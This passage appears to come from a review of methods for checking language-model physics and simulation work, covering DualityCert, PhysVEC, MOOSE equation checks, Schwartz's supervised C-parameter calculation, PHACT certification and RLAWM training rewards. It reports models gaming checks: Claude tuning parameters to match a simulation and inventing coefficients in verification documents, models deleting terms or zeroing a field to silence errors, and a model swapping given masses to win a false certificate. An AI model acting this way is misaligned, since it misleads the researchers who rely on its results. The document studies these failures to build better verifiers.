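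A model could cheat by returning the first theory as the second, because any theory matches itself. DualityCert therefore rejects exact copies. A copy with renamed fields is still the same theory, so this guard works only if the software also detects renamed copies.

For 111 of the 145 claims, the last check is stricter than the ones during the repair, because the chiral-ring test covers combinations of up to five fields instead of three. A model therefore can't pass just by adjusting its answer until the shorter test stops failing. For the other 34 claims, which the software sorts by R-charge, the two checks are identical. The software also never shows the model the mismatched numbers, since seeing them would make it easier to tune the charges until the numbers agreed.

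Yu preregistered the study, fixing the comparisons and statistics before collecting the main results. Yu ran each method three times on all 145 claims. The table shows the share of claims repaired. Its last row is calculated from the reported differences between the two methods with 11 attempts.

| Method | Maximum attempts | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 8.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
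| Retry after a bare "failed" message | 5 | 16.6% | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Retry with names of failed tests hidden | 5 | 14.7% | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Retry with names and categories of failed tests | 5 | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Independent attempts | 11 | 41.8% | 17.0% | 54.0% |
| Single attempt, then both main kinds of retry | 11 | 31.5% | 31.7% | 45.0% |

Retrying after a failure message with no details raised the success rate by 8.3 percentage points on DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 on Qwen-Plus. Some gain is unsurprising when a model gets up to five attempts instead of one, but the gain depends on having a check to determine when to stop.

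Naming the failed tests and their categories, such as "anomaly", added another 8.7 points on Qwen-Plus. Replacing the names with neutral labels removed 6.4 points, so most of that gain came from the names themselves. On DeepSeek-Chat and MiniMax-M2.5, Yu found no significant benefit from the names.

With 11 attempts available, the better strategy depended on the model. Combining the single attempt with both kinds of retry did 10.3 points worse than making independent attempts on DeepSeek-Chat, but 14.7 points better on Qwen-Plus. The combined strategy reached about 32% on both models, so the reversal is almost entirely because independent attempts worked much better on DeepSeek-Chat.

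Qwen-Plus's independent attempts seem to have failed repeatedly on the same claims. If every attempt had a separate 6.9% chance of success, 11 attempts would repair 54% of the claims, but they repaired only 17%. The same calculation for DeepSeek-Chat gives 61%, but it repaired 42%.

The comparison's setup also favors independent attempts, because a malformed answer ended a series of retries, while the independent method moved on to its next attempt. With named feedback, about a third of DeepSeek-Chat's and Qwen-Plus's repairs ended in invalid output. The results therefore don't show that feedback itself is useless for DeepSeek-Chat.

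Claims with two errors were much harder to repair than claims with one. In exploratory runs on 120 claims with two errors each, DeepSeek-Chat repaired at most eight with any method. A successful repair means only that the new pair received a certificate, and the pair may still not be a true duality.

### Testing a simulation where the answer is known

Simulation code can also be tested on a smaller problem that has an exact solution. Even if nobody knows the result for 200 interacting particles, researchers can run the same program on two particles and compare its output with the exact solution. Deng and colleagues use this idea in PhysVEC, their system for checking quantum simulation code.

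PhysVEC has one component that writes the code and another that makes it run. The second tests each function separately, so it can find many errors at once instead of stopping at the first. This matters because a program with ten functions, each with a 90% chance of being correct, has only about a 35% chance of working.

Another component then checks the physics. It compares the code with a list of requirements for the task, runs the program on cases with known answers, and finishes with the convergence test mentioned earlier. The known answers come from small systems that can be solved exactly, from symmetries, and from special cases with a published formula.

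In one task, electrons hop between sites in a trap. The test case has two sites, two electrons with opposite spins, and a hopping strength of 1, with the trap and the force between the electrons switched off. Each electron then has energy levels of −1 and +1. Both can occupy the lower level because their spins differ, so the lowest total energy is −2, and the code's result must be within 5% of that. Code that left out the hopping for one electron would give −1 and fail.

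This case doesn't test the parts that are switched off. It also can't detect a reversed sign in the hopping, because the levels would still be −1 and +1. A second case can test the force between the electrons. If they attract each other with strength 4 when they share a site, the correct energy is −2 − √8, or about −4.83. Code with the wrong sign for this force would make them repel and give −0.83.

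In the trap task, the list of requirements exposed the errors. Qwen3-Max's code used the wrong trap depth and did not rescale the electron density. After PhysVEC corrected both, the program passed all six known-answer tests. PhysVEC then doubled the number of optimization sweeps from 40 to 80, which showed that the energy had converged. The final density closely matched the published figure.

Deng and colleagues assembled 100 tasks from 21 published papers, but they ran the physics checks on only five because the checks required so much computing. On those five, PhysVEC completed more tasks than two simpler systems with each of the four models tested. The simpler systems lacked the list of requirements that people had written for each task, which included details such as the correct hopping strength, so the comparison doesn't show how much the known-answer tests contributed.

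People also wrote the known-answer tests, which limits the method's use on new problems. Deng and colleagues want future systems to generate both automatically. They add that models sometimes fail to fix a subtle error in the Hamiltonian even after several rounds of checking.

### Code that runs but solves the wrong equations

A program can also compare the equations in the code with the equations the user wanted. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating heat, stress and fluid flow. Users describe a simulation in an input file made of blocks, and each block adds a known term to the equations. A checker can therefore reconstruct the equations from the file without running the simulation.

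In one example, a model had to simulate how a steel rod heats up over time but left out the time-derivative block. MOOSE ran without an error and calculated the final, steady temperatures instead. Suppose the rod starts at 0 °C and one end is then held at 100 °C while the other stays at 0 °C. The middle should warm gradually, but the faulty simulation would put it at 50 °C from the start. A range check would accept that temperature because it is physically possible.

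Song and colleagues score each input file by the share of required items it gets right, with more weight on errors that change the type of equation. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, the wrong main term 3, and the wrong type of boundary condition 2. In a simplified rod problem with a time derivative, a heat-conduction term and two boundary conditions, the weights total 11. Leaving out the time derivative lowers the score to 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. A file needs at least 0.85 to count as faithful to the request.

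The paper's benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 problems with reference files written by experts. The main experiment compared two kinds of feedback by sending one group of files back to the model with MOOSE's error messages and the other with a list of differences between the intended and reconstructed equations. Both groups used the same software to fill in missing technical settings.

| Model | Feedback | Runs | Runs and scores at least 0.85 | Runs but scores below 0.85 |
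|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

With error messages alone, roughly 87 of the 220 files ran but solved the wrong problem. Feedback about the equations reduced this to between 61 and 69. The criterion for running was lenient, since a file counted if MOOSE began solving before the first error or showed no error within two seconds.

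Error messages can even make the physics worse, because a model can remove an error by deleting the faulty block. In one elasticity problem, a model deleted the stress terms and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. Song and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to favor files that would run, and the number that ran rose from 4 to 16 out of 20. One of the files that ran was supposed to simulate heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional piece of steel, but the model had simplified it to simulate only heat spreading along a line.

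Equation feedback works best when a term is missing. In one problem, a substance v decays and produces a substance u, which is absent at the start. The model left out the production term, so its equations did not connect the two substances, and it set the wrong kind of boundary condition for u. The checker reported both errors, and one round of corrections raised the score from 0.62 to 0.98.

Part of the improvement comes from having the model write out the equations before the code. In a separate comparison, this step alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score from 0.744 to 0.800, and checking the equations then raised it only to 0.816. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained more from the check. Its score rose from 0.599 to 0.668 when it wrote out the equations, and to 0.782 when they were also checked.

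The score is much less sensitive to wrong numbers. If a file has the right equation but a thermal conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3, heat spreads ten times too slowly, and the score may stay close to 1. Of 766 imperfect files, 12.5% had only errors of this kind, and their average score was 0.94. Song and colleagues therefore also compared material values separately. Of the 176 files they could assess this way, 32 had good equations but poor values.

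Outside the benchmark there is no expert's file to compare with, so a language model reads the user's request and writes down the intended equations, which the checker uses as the standard. If the model misreads the request, the comparison can't detect the modeling drift.

### A particle-physics calculation under supervision

In *Vibe physics*, Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in December 2025. Schwartz wrote only text prompts and had Claude do the calculations, code and figures. The account covers a single project and appeared on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude. It is useful mainly as a record of which errors occurred and how they were found.

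Models have improved since then. The physics blog 4gravitons reports that good science AIs can now consistently follow an established research recipe, and describes one such project that cost about $1,000 and needed little guidance.

The calculation was about the C-parameter, a number from 0 to 1 that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. If the collision produces three particles, C is at most 3/4, a value it reaches when the particles share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees. Just above 3/4, the usual approximation contains logarithms that grow without limit and produce a false spike. The goal was to sum these logarithms to all orders, which replaces the spike with a smooth curve.

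After three days, Claude had a 20-page draft with curves that agreed with a simulation. Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. Agreement with a simulation is poor evidence if the model can change the theory until the two agree.

| Error | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| The central formula came from a different physical system | Hours of checking by Schwartz |
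| An uncertainty band left out one source of uncertainty, and Claude had smoothed the curve | Schwartz's review of the plot |
| The draft assumed that low-energy radiation changes C in proportion to its energy | A new derivation from first principles |
| Documents meant to verify the formulas contained invented coefficients | Schwartz's review of the documents |
| Various bugs in the equations and code | Standard cross-checks |

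The wrong central formula was the most serious error because every later result depended on it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz also missed the error at first. Once Schwartz told Claude which part was wrong, Claude derived a new formula and redid the calculations.

Claude had to be told which cross-checks to run, but it could do each one in about five minutes. Schwartz writes that each of them revealed bugs. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), shows how the checks work.

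One check uses the fact that the formula splits the collision into three parts: the initial high-energy process, the narrow jets of particles, and the low-energy radiation. The boundary between the parts is an arbitrary energy scale, so moving it must not change the prediction. Each part has a number γ that describes how it changes when the scale moves, and the numbers must satisfy

γ(high-energy) = γ(jets) + γ(low-energy).

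With five types of quark, the paper's formulas give −28.1 on the left and −40.6 + 12.5 on the right, so the check passes. Each of these values includes a multiple of ln 3. If Claude had omitted that term from the jets alone, the right side would be −15.7 + 12.5 = −3.2, and the check would fail.

If the ln 3 terms were missing from all three parts, however, both sides would equal −15.7 and the check would pass. The calculation would also agree with a coefficient that Catani and Webber published, because the ln 3 terms cancel there too. Only a separate calculation of at least one part would reveal the error. This was a real risk, because Schwartz had questioned a ln 3 term in the draft and Claude admitted that it had been "masking the problem".

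Another check is to switch off the summation of the logarithms, which should recover the ordinary approximation. In the paper, the two curves nearly coincide. A further check is to subtract the predicted logarithms from simulated data. If their coefficients are right, the remainder levels off as C approaches 3/4 from above. A wrong coefficient for the squared logarithm would leave a term that more than doubles as the distance from 3/4 shrinks from 0.00375 to 0.000375.

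Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had struggled with. Agreement among all three was a good sign but wasn't reliable, because in a few places they had all missed the same terms. None of them could work out what to do with a leftover log(4π).

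## Combining the verdicts and returning failures to the model

In the C-parameter project, Schwartz worked out what each failed cross-check meant and told Claude what to fix. An automated pipeline needs a fixed procedure for combining the verdicts of the algebra and physics checks and deciding what to send back to the model.

### Four outcomes and a third verdict

If each check either passes or fails, there are four outcomes.

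| Algebra check | Physics check | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | No error, or an error that neither check can see | Issue a certificate that lists the tests |
| passes | fails | A wrong premise, a spurious root, or a rule used outside its scope | Confirm the rule's scope, then compare the premises with the question |
| fails | passes | An algebra slip | Return the first invalid step |
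| fails | fails | An algebra slip, perhaps with a wrong premise as well | Return the first invalid step, then run both checks again |

The four landing times in the first section, 4 s, −1 s, 3 s and −2 s, fall into these four rows in that order. But the 3 s answer from the model that started the ball on the ground also belongs in the first row, because it passed both checks.

When both checks fail, the program has to run them again after the algebra is fixed, because the premise may also be wrong. For example, suppose a model is finding the final speed when the 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s sticks to a 1 kg cart at rest. It wrongly conserves kinetic energy, which gives 1.5v² = 9, then multiplies by 1.5 instead of dividing. It gets v² = 13.5 and a speed of 3.67 m/s. The algebra check rejects the step, and the physics check finds a final momentum of 11 kg·m/s instead of 6. Fixing the algebra gives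 2.45 m/s, which passes the algebra check, but the momentum is still wrong at 7.35 kg·m/s, so the premise must be wrong too.

A failed algebra check shows that the derivation is faulty, but the answer may still be right, as when GPT-4 reached Snell's law through impossible intermediate lines. If the physics check fails, the answer itself is impossible, provided the rule applies to the problem. A program that returns only "rejected" doesn't tell the model whether to look for a slip in the algebra or reconsider its starting equation.

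Either check can also end undecided, as earlier sections described, so the procedure needs a third verdict, "cannot tell":

```
run both checks on every line of the derivation

if the algebra check fails:
    return the first invalid step; rerun both checks after the repair
else if the physics check fails:
    confirm the rule's scope
    compare the premises with the question; return the conflict
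else if either check cannot tell:
    try a stronger test; if none exists, ask a person
else:
    issue a certificate that lists the tests
```

An answer that fails the physics check should fail overall, even if the algebra check returns "cannot tell", because a physically impossible answer is wrong even when its algebra is correct. In every other case the program should keep "cannot tell" as it is, since counting it as a pass would let errors through and counting it as a failure would penalize correct answers that the software can't handle. The verifier in *World Models in Words* abstained on 7.2% of the descriptions in an audit, mostly because the problem didn't specify friction or elasticity.

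Asking a person about every unclear case is expensive. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a compromise for grading outputs when the verdict depends on meaning, such as whether a proposed rule explains all the observations. Claude and GPT judge each output independently. If they disagree on more than 25% of the outputs in a round, a person reviews every disagreement and decides the verdict. Otherwise, the researchers treat the disagreements as random differences on borderline cases.

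### Which errors each check catches

The table applies the two checks to seven kinds of error, using examples from earlier sections.

| Error | Example | Algebra check | Physics check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented algebraic rule | o1 kept two γ5 factors "separate" to avoid a zero | Catches it if the program declares γ5 as a matrix | Catches it only if the result breaks a law |
| Dropped factor | A pendulum's period without the 2π | Catches it if the factor disappears between two lines | Misses it if the factor has no units and the result breaks no limit |
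| Wrong law | Conserving kinetic energy when two carts stick together | Misses it | Catches it by testing momentum |
| Wrong boundary condition | A wavefunction that isn't zero at the walls of a box | Misses it | Catches it by evaluating the function at the walls |
| Spurious root | A landing time of −1 s | Misses it | Catches it by requiring a positive time |
| Approximation outside its range | Replacing sin θ with θ at 90 degrees | Misses it if the program accepts the approximation as a premise | Catches it only if the program stores the range |
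| Answer to a different question | The landing time of a ball thrown from the ground | Misses it | Usually misses it |

The last two errors are the hardest to catch because they usually give reasonable results. For a 1 m pendulum released at 90 degrees, the small-angle formula gives a period of 2.0 s, while the true period is about 2.4 s. Both values are positive and have the right units. Catching either error requires rereading the question.

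*CMPhysBench* gives a rough idea of how common some of these errors were in 2025. The benchmark contains 520 graduate-level calculation problems in condensed matter physics, and the best model, Grok 4, solved about 29% of them. The researchers asked GPT-4o to infer the causes of the models' wrong answers. They left out Grok 4's answers because they couldn't see its reasoning.

GPT-4o sorted the errors into eight categories. The largest was misuse of a concept or physical model, which includes choosing the wrong law. It accounted for 66.5% of GPT-4o's own errors, 56.3% of DeepSeek-V3's and 51.6% of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, but less than 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Mathematical or logical errors typically made up 20–30% of a model's errors, though the figure for o4-mini was 31.0%. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 27.0% of QwQ-32B's errors but only 7.5%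 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Errors in units or dimensions made up less than 2%.

If these labels are right, an algebra check alone would have missed most of the errors of several models. But the labels are one language model's guesses about why it and other models failed. They should be treated with caution because, in the same paper, GPT-4o's grades for answers had a correlation of only 0.56 with those of human experts. A program that compared the structure of the formulas reached 0.90.

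A units check could flag more than 2% of wrong answers, despite the low figure for unit errors. A model that uses the wrong law may also get the wrong units, and GPT-4o could have labeled that mistake as a conceptual error.

### How a single score hides an impossible answer

Some grading systems combine their verdicts into one score. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) presents one called EngJudge, which grades solutions to 696 engineering problems with diagrams. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, must divide each solution into eight stages, including assumptions, choice of equations, algebra and final answer. A model judge starts each stage at 10 points and subtracts 2 for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one, 7 for a major one and 10 for a critical one.

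EngJudge then lowers the score of any stage that depends on a faulty one. If Y is a stage's own score, its adjusted score is

S = Y × (average adjusted score of the stages it depends on)/10.

If the choice of equations has an adjusted score of 3 and the algebra depends only on that stage, the score for flawless algebra drops from 10 to 3. Only the original stage scores still show that the algebra was right.

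EngJudge averages the adjusted scores and subtracts points for missing stages. Finally, it applies three more penalties:

final score = average × (1 − coverage penalty) × (1 − verbosity penalty) × 0.9^F.

F is 1 if the solution contains something physically impossible or inconsistent, such as a negative absolute temperature or a violation of a conservation law. Breaking a physical law therefore carries a 10% penalty at this stage.

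EngJudge also limits the score of a stage with an impossible result, which can add to the penalty. But suppose the judge gives zero for an impossible final answer and full marks for the other seven stages. If no other stage depends on the final answer, the average is 8.75 and the final score is 7.9 out of 10. A physically possible but slightly careless solution could get the same score, and an engineer who saw only the number couldn't tell which solution to discard.

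EngJudge isn't lenient overall, since neither of the two models tested averaged above 4 in any subject. Its scores were also close to those of human graders, with a correlation of 0.975 and an average difference of 0.67 points. Human graders give partial credit for good work that leads to a bad answer, which makes sense in an exam, but someone deciding whether to build a design needs the physics verdict by itself.

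### A program that issues the verdict

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* describes PHACT, a system that gives no partial credit. A language model proposes a design, and ordinary code checks whether the design satisfies the relevant equations. The verdict is "certified", "impossible" or, if the request is outside what the code can calculate, "unknown".

The researchers wrote 50 feasible requests and 25 impossible ones in five fields, including drone rotors, electrical filters and DNA strands. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a valid design for 26 of the feasible requests by itself and for 44 with PHACT. Of the six failures with PHACT, two were timeouts. In three others the model stopped without reaching a verdict, and in one it declared a feasible request impossible.

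That last failure shows a limit of the "impossible" verdict. PHACT reaches this verdict when several different attempts fail for the same physical reason, but that doesn't prove every design would fail. A "certified" verdict is stronger because it concerns one specific design.

Even a correct calculation can certify the wrong thing. One impossible request concerned two orbiting bodies with masses of 36 and 29 times that of the Sun. The model had to verify that their *chirp mass*, which determines how the frequency of their gravitational waves rises, was 50 solar masses. The formula is

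M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5)/(m₁ + m₂)^(1/5),

which gives 28.1. In one version of the checker, the model supplied the masses as well as the claimed result. It could replace the given masses with two of about 57.4 solar masses each, which do have a chirp mass of 50. The checker would then certify a correct calculation about different bodies. This kind of substitution succeeded in 10 of 15 trials on three such requests.

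PHACT prevents the substitution by reading the masses from the request and calculating the chirp mass itself. The model can change only quantities that the request leaves open. With this design, PHACT issued no false certificates in 80 trials, including 15 with a deliberately introduced software fault. The version that trusted the model's inputs was less vulnerable outside astrophysics. Across all 25 impossible requests, it issued two false certificates for Gemini and one for Llama 3.3 70B.

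The researchers also told Gemini, working without PHACT, that it could answer "impossible". It then answered two impossible requests with designs that passed the equations, down from seven, but it also refused four feasible requests. Permission to refuse therefore explains only part of PHACT's advantage.

A certificate covers only the equations in the code. The certificate for drug formulations uses a standard theory of the forces between small particles in a liquid, so a certified formulation could still fail in a laboratory if forces outside that theory matter. The guarantee also depends on the program reading the request correctly. If it stored 63 solar masses instead of 36, it would derive the wrong chirp mass even if the model made no mistake.

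The language model contributed little to the physics when the formulas were simple. A short program without a language model solved all seven filter problems and all seven chirp-mass problems that the researchers tried. The model is more useful for interpreting requests in ordinary language and for searching for answers that no formula gives directly.

### Adding a model judge to the rules

Fixed rules can't assess everything in a written solution, so some systems add a model judge. *World Models in Words* did this for problems with images. Each model being tested had to describe the initial situation, the change and the result before giving its answer. The rules checked, for example, that gravity pointed down and that an object accelerated in the direction of the net force. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same descriptions and looked for nine kinds of error.

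The combined system kept every error that either the rules or the judge reported. Across 194 problems and four models, it assigned 813 error labels, compared with 120 for the rules alone. This 6.8-fold increase doesn't measure how many more real errors the system caught, because the count includes false alarms and one description can receive several labels.

*World Models in Words* doesn't report how many of the 693 extra labels were right. In an audit of 400 descriptions, two people with physics training agreed with 84% of the verifier's labels. If the same share of the 813 labels were correct, about 130 would be wrong. Even if all 130 came from the judge, 563 of the 693 extra labels, or 81%, would be correct. But the audit oversampled rare kinds of error and left out ambiguous cases, so the 84% may not apply to these 813 labels.

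Planting known errors gives a more direct measurement. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with records of AI agents carrying out medical tasks. Fixed rules caught 71% of the planted errors, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If the rules and the judges missed errors independently, together they would miss 29% of 13%, or about 4%. The actual 3% suggests that they mostly missed different errors. The same experiment in physics would also need correct solutions, to count false alarms.

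False alarms accumulate when either component can reject an answer. If the rules wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers and the judge independently rejected 10%, together they would reject 14.5% of correct answers. Su and colleagues avoid some of these false alarms in SciIF by having judges decide only the "cannot tell" cases, but the judges then can't catch an error that a rule has passed.

Reporting rule violations separately from a judge's objections would let a user choose how to treat each. Anyone can repeat the calculation behind a rule violation, while a judge's objection is a reason to look more closely. Numerical tools can make a judge's approval more reliable, as *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) found for one of its models.

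Depending on the model, 18% to 42% of correct answers came with a description that the verifier judged physically invalid. A score based only on final answers would count all of these as successes, although some of the descriptions may have been valid, since the verifier makes mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 76% of the problems correctly, had the lowest rate of descriptions judged invalid.

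### What to send back

After a failure, the program can return anything from just "failed" to a specific correction. In the DualityCert experiments from the previous section, naming the failed tests clearly helped only one of three models.

The source of the feedback also matters. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a review of ways to combine language models with rules, cites earlier research in which models became less accurate when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback. In another experiment, about 12% of the plans a language model produced on its own worked. Feedback from a reliable checker raised the success rate to 82% in one planning domain.

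PHACT compared three kinds of feedback. One reported only the size of the violation, another gave a correction, and the most detailed kind identified the input to change and traced its effect on the result. The table shows the average number of attempts before a design passed.

| Task | Size of violation | Correction | Input to change and its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical filter | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
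| Drug formulation | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| DNA strand with two requirements | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.70 |

Detailed feedback made little difference for the filter, because the model could solve the formula without it. The cutoff frequency is 1/(2πRC), so a 1,000 Hz filter with a capacitance of 100 nanofarads needs a resistance of about 1,590 ohms. The DNA task was harder because a change that helps with one requirement can spoil the other. On that task, the most detailed feedback saved an average of 0.8 attempts.

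In *World Models in Words*, one round of feedback raised the share of valid descriptions by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Having the model write eight descriptions and keeping the highest-scoring one raised it by 3 to 7 points. Part of the second gain is an artifact of the evaluation, because the verifier that chose the description also helped decide whether it was valid.

Feedback can also lead a model to remove the symptom without fixing the error, as happened when a model deleted the stress terms from a MOOSE file to stop an error message. A model can do the same without feedback when it notices an impossible result in its own derivation.

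### A contradiction removed by changing the problem

Yang and colleagues give an example of this kind of modeling drift. A spring pushes a positively charged ball of mass m along a smooth horizontal track from A to B. The ball reaches B with speed √(gR), then follows a quarter-circle of radius R up to O, which is R above B and R to its right. From B onward, an electric field pushes the ball up and to the right at 45 degrees with a force of √2 mg. The problem is to find the ball's speed v at O.

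The horizontal and vertical parts of the electric force are both mg, so the field does work mgR + mgR = 2mgR over the arc, while gravity does −mgR. The kinetic energy starts at mgR/2 and increases by mgR, so v² = 3gR.

The model wrote that B was a height R above A, although the track between them is horizontal in the problem. It then misapplied the relation between work and energy and got v² = −gR, which is impossible because a squared speed can't be negative. But the model left the geometry unchanged and set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction from its own version of the problem.

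A physics check on the line v² = −gR would catch the error, but a check of only the final answer might not, because the model had removed the negative value by then. With the correct geometry, the ball couldn't reach O without the field, because a speed of √(gR) is only enough to climb R/2.

### Two rewards for training

Yang and colleagues try to prevent drift by training the model. Their method, RLAWM, uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The model writes its assumptions, the relevant laws and a plan. It then writes the solution as structured steps, which a small language model translates into Python.

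The modeling reward compares the first part with a reference description of the problem:

R_M = (F1_law + F1_link + F1_assumption)/3.

The first term concerns whether the model applied the right law to the right quantity, such as using work and energy to find the ball's v on the arc. The second concerns whether the equations share the right variables, such as the speed at O, which also determines the ball's path afterward. The third concerns whether each law comes with the assumptions it needs, such as a smooth track.

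An F1 score is twice the number of matching items divided by the total number of items in both lists. If the reference has four items, the model lists five, and three match, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. Both missing and invented assumptions lower it. GPT-4o-mini extracts the items from both texts and helps match those that are worded differently. A fixed formula then calculates the score.

The solving reward is the share of physics tests that the translated solution passes:

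R_S = (tests passed)/(all tests).

A language model writes the tests for each problem by adapting laws from a library of 147 templates. The researchers collected the templates from reference solutions in PhysReason, a set of 1,200 physics problems. Creating tests for the 1,080 training problems cost $5.35. Some tests check a law, others check whether the solution's quantities agree with one another, and others change an input and check how the output responds.

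A second attempt at the ball problem shows why the method needs both rewards. It listed the right forces and noted that gravity cancels the vertical part of the electric force. It then concluded that the ball's speed doesn't change, which leaves out the work done by the horizontal part, and got v² = gR instead of 3gR. The modeling reward doesn't catch this error because the listed forces are correct, but an energy test does.

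Tests other than the energy test can miss the wrong speed. After O, the ball accelerates to the right at g and keeps its vertical speed, so its path is y² = 2v²x/g. The wrong speed gives y² = 2Rx, which agrees with the rest of the wrong solution. Increasing R by 10% raises the speed by about 4.9% under both the right and the wrong formula. Yang and colleagues print a simplified checker with three tests for this problem. The wrong solution would fail only the energy test and get a solving reward of 2/3.

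The full reward also includes R_A, the share of final answers that match the reference:

R = 0.4R_M + 0.4R_S + 0.2R_A.

A solution gets a reward of 0.8 if its modeling is perfect and it passes all tests but its final answer is wrong, and 0.2 if only its final answer is correct. These weights would be a poor way to decide whether to accept an answer, but they are useful in training because the training method compares eight attempts at each problem and learns only from differences in their rewards. When rewards depended only on final answers, all eight were equal in 29.9% of groups. Adding the tests reduced this to 9.3%.

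### Gains and failures

The researchers trained three small open models and compared their method with four other reward schemes, one based on final answers and three on model judges. The table shows the average percentage of sub-questions that each model answered correctly. PHYSICS is a separate set of university-level problems.

| Model | PhysReason, best alternative | PhysReason, RLAWM | PHYSICS, best alternative | PHYSICS, RLAWM |
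|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.6 | 44.8 | 17.9 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 | 47.9 | 23.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.0 | 30.6 | 16.7 | 18.3 |

The largest gains were 12.2 points on PhysReason, or about 15 of its 120 test problems, and 5.2 points on PHYSICS, or about five of 99. Two more training runs of Qwen3-VL-8B with different random seeds scored 47.3 and 49.1 on PhysReason, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the gain there. In quantum mechanics, however, the same model scored 21.9, below the best alternative's 23.8. Yang and colleagues suggest that the modeling reward captures abstract operator algebra less well than explicit coordinates.

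Both rewards improved accuracy on PhysReason. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.8 when trained on final answers alone, 44.0 with the modeling reward added, 45.3 with the solving reward instead, and 47.9 with both. Because these scores measure accuracy, they are only indirect evidence of whether the models changed the premises less often.

Before reinforcement learning, RLAWM also trains the model on example solutions in the new format. Without this stage, the same model scored only 37.3, compared with 31.4 for a judge that could see the reference solution. The rewards therefore help even without the examples, but the highest scores depend on both.

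The tests sometimes gave the wrong reward. They completely rejected 4.9% of the solutions that ran properly and had correct answers. Another correct solution, about a gas cycle, lost part of its reward because it defined W as the work done on the gas, while the checker defined it as the work done by the gas. Both conventions are valid, but they give W opposite signs, so the solution failed four of the nine tests and received a reward of 0.56.

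The checker also gave zero to 19.4% of all attempts, mostly because the translated code crashed or its variables didn't match the names in the tests. In many of these cases the right verdict would have been "cannot tell", because the tests hadn't found a physical error.

The researchers report a miss rate of 15.8%. Most misses involved a mistake in the last simplification, after the solution had passed every physics test. In one circuit problem, the model correctly found the two frequencies at which the power falls to half its maximum. Their difference is R/L, where R is now the resistance and L the inductance, but the model wrote R/(2L) as its final answer. With 10 ohms and 0.1 henries, that gives 50 per second instead of 100.

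The solution passed every test because the tests read the difference from the code, where it was correct, and never compared it with the written answer. An algebra check that subtracted the written answer from the code's value would have found the error. RLAWM instead relies on the final-answer reward to penalize such mistakes, and that reward requires a reference answer.

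## Measuring how often the checks are wrong

Every problem in PhysReason has a reference answer, so Yang and colleagues could measure how often RLAWM's tests rejected correct solutions. On new problems nobody knows which answers are right, so researchers have to measure a checker's error rates beforehand. They give it answers already known to be right or wrong, then separately count the wrong answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects.

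### Planting known errors

The wrong answers should cover every kind of error in the previous section's table, since a checker may catch every spurious root and still miss every wrong boundary condition. The correct answers should include unusual forms and special cases. For example, the ground-state energy of a particle in a box can be written as h²/(8mL²) instead of π²ħ²/(2mL²), since h = 2πħ. The ground-state energy of a particle on a ring is zero, so including that answer tests whether the checker wrongly applies the box's rule to the ring.

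*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested how well language models check medical physics calculations, such as the beam output needed for a radiation treatment. Half of the calculations contained one planted error, and the rest were correct. One of the planted errors leaves out a correction for distance. Suppose a hospital calibrates its beam 101.5 cm from the source, but the tumor is 100 cm away. The beam is (101.5/100)², or 1.03, times as strong at the tumor, so a calculation without the correction would give the patient 3% too much radiation.

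Twelve models checked the calculations, once with the full working and once with only the final result. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Errors caught, full working | False alarms, full working | Errors caught, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
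| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

Mistral Large 3 caught 90% of the wrong results, but it also flagged 85% of the correct ones. Because a program that flagged everything would catch 100% of the errors, Nusrat subtracts the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. Mistral Large 3 scores 5 points on this measure, and GPT-6.1-Sol scores 97. A simple program that did no calculation and only flagged results outside the usual range caught 37% of the wrong results and flagged 5% of the correct ones, for a score of 32.

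False alarms can also do damage. All 18 of those that GPT-6-Luna raised on bare results came with a wrong "correction", so a hospital that followed its advice would have replaced a correct number with a wrong one.

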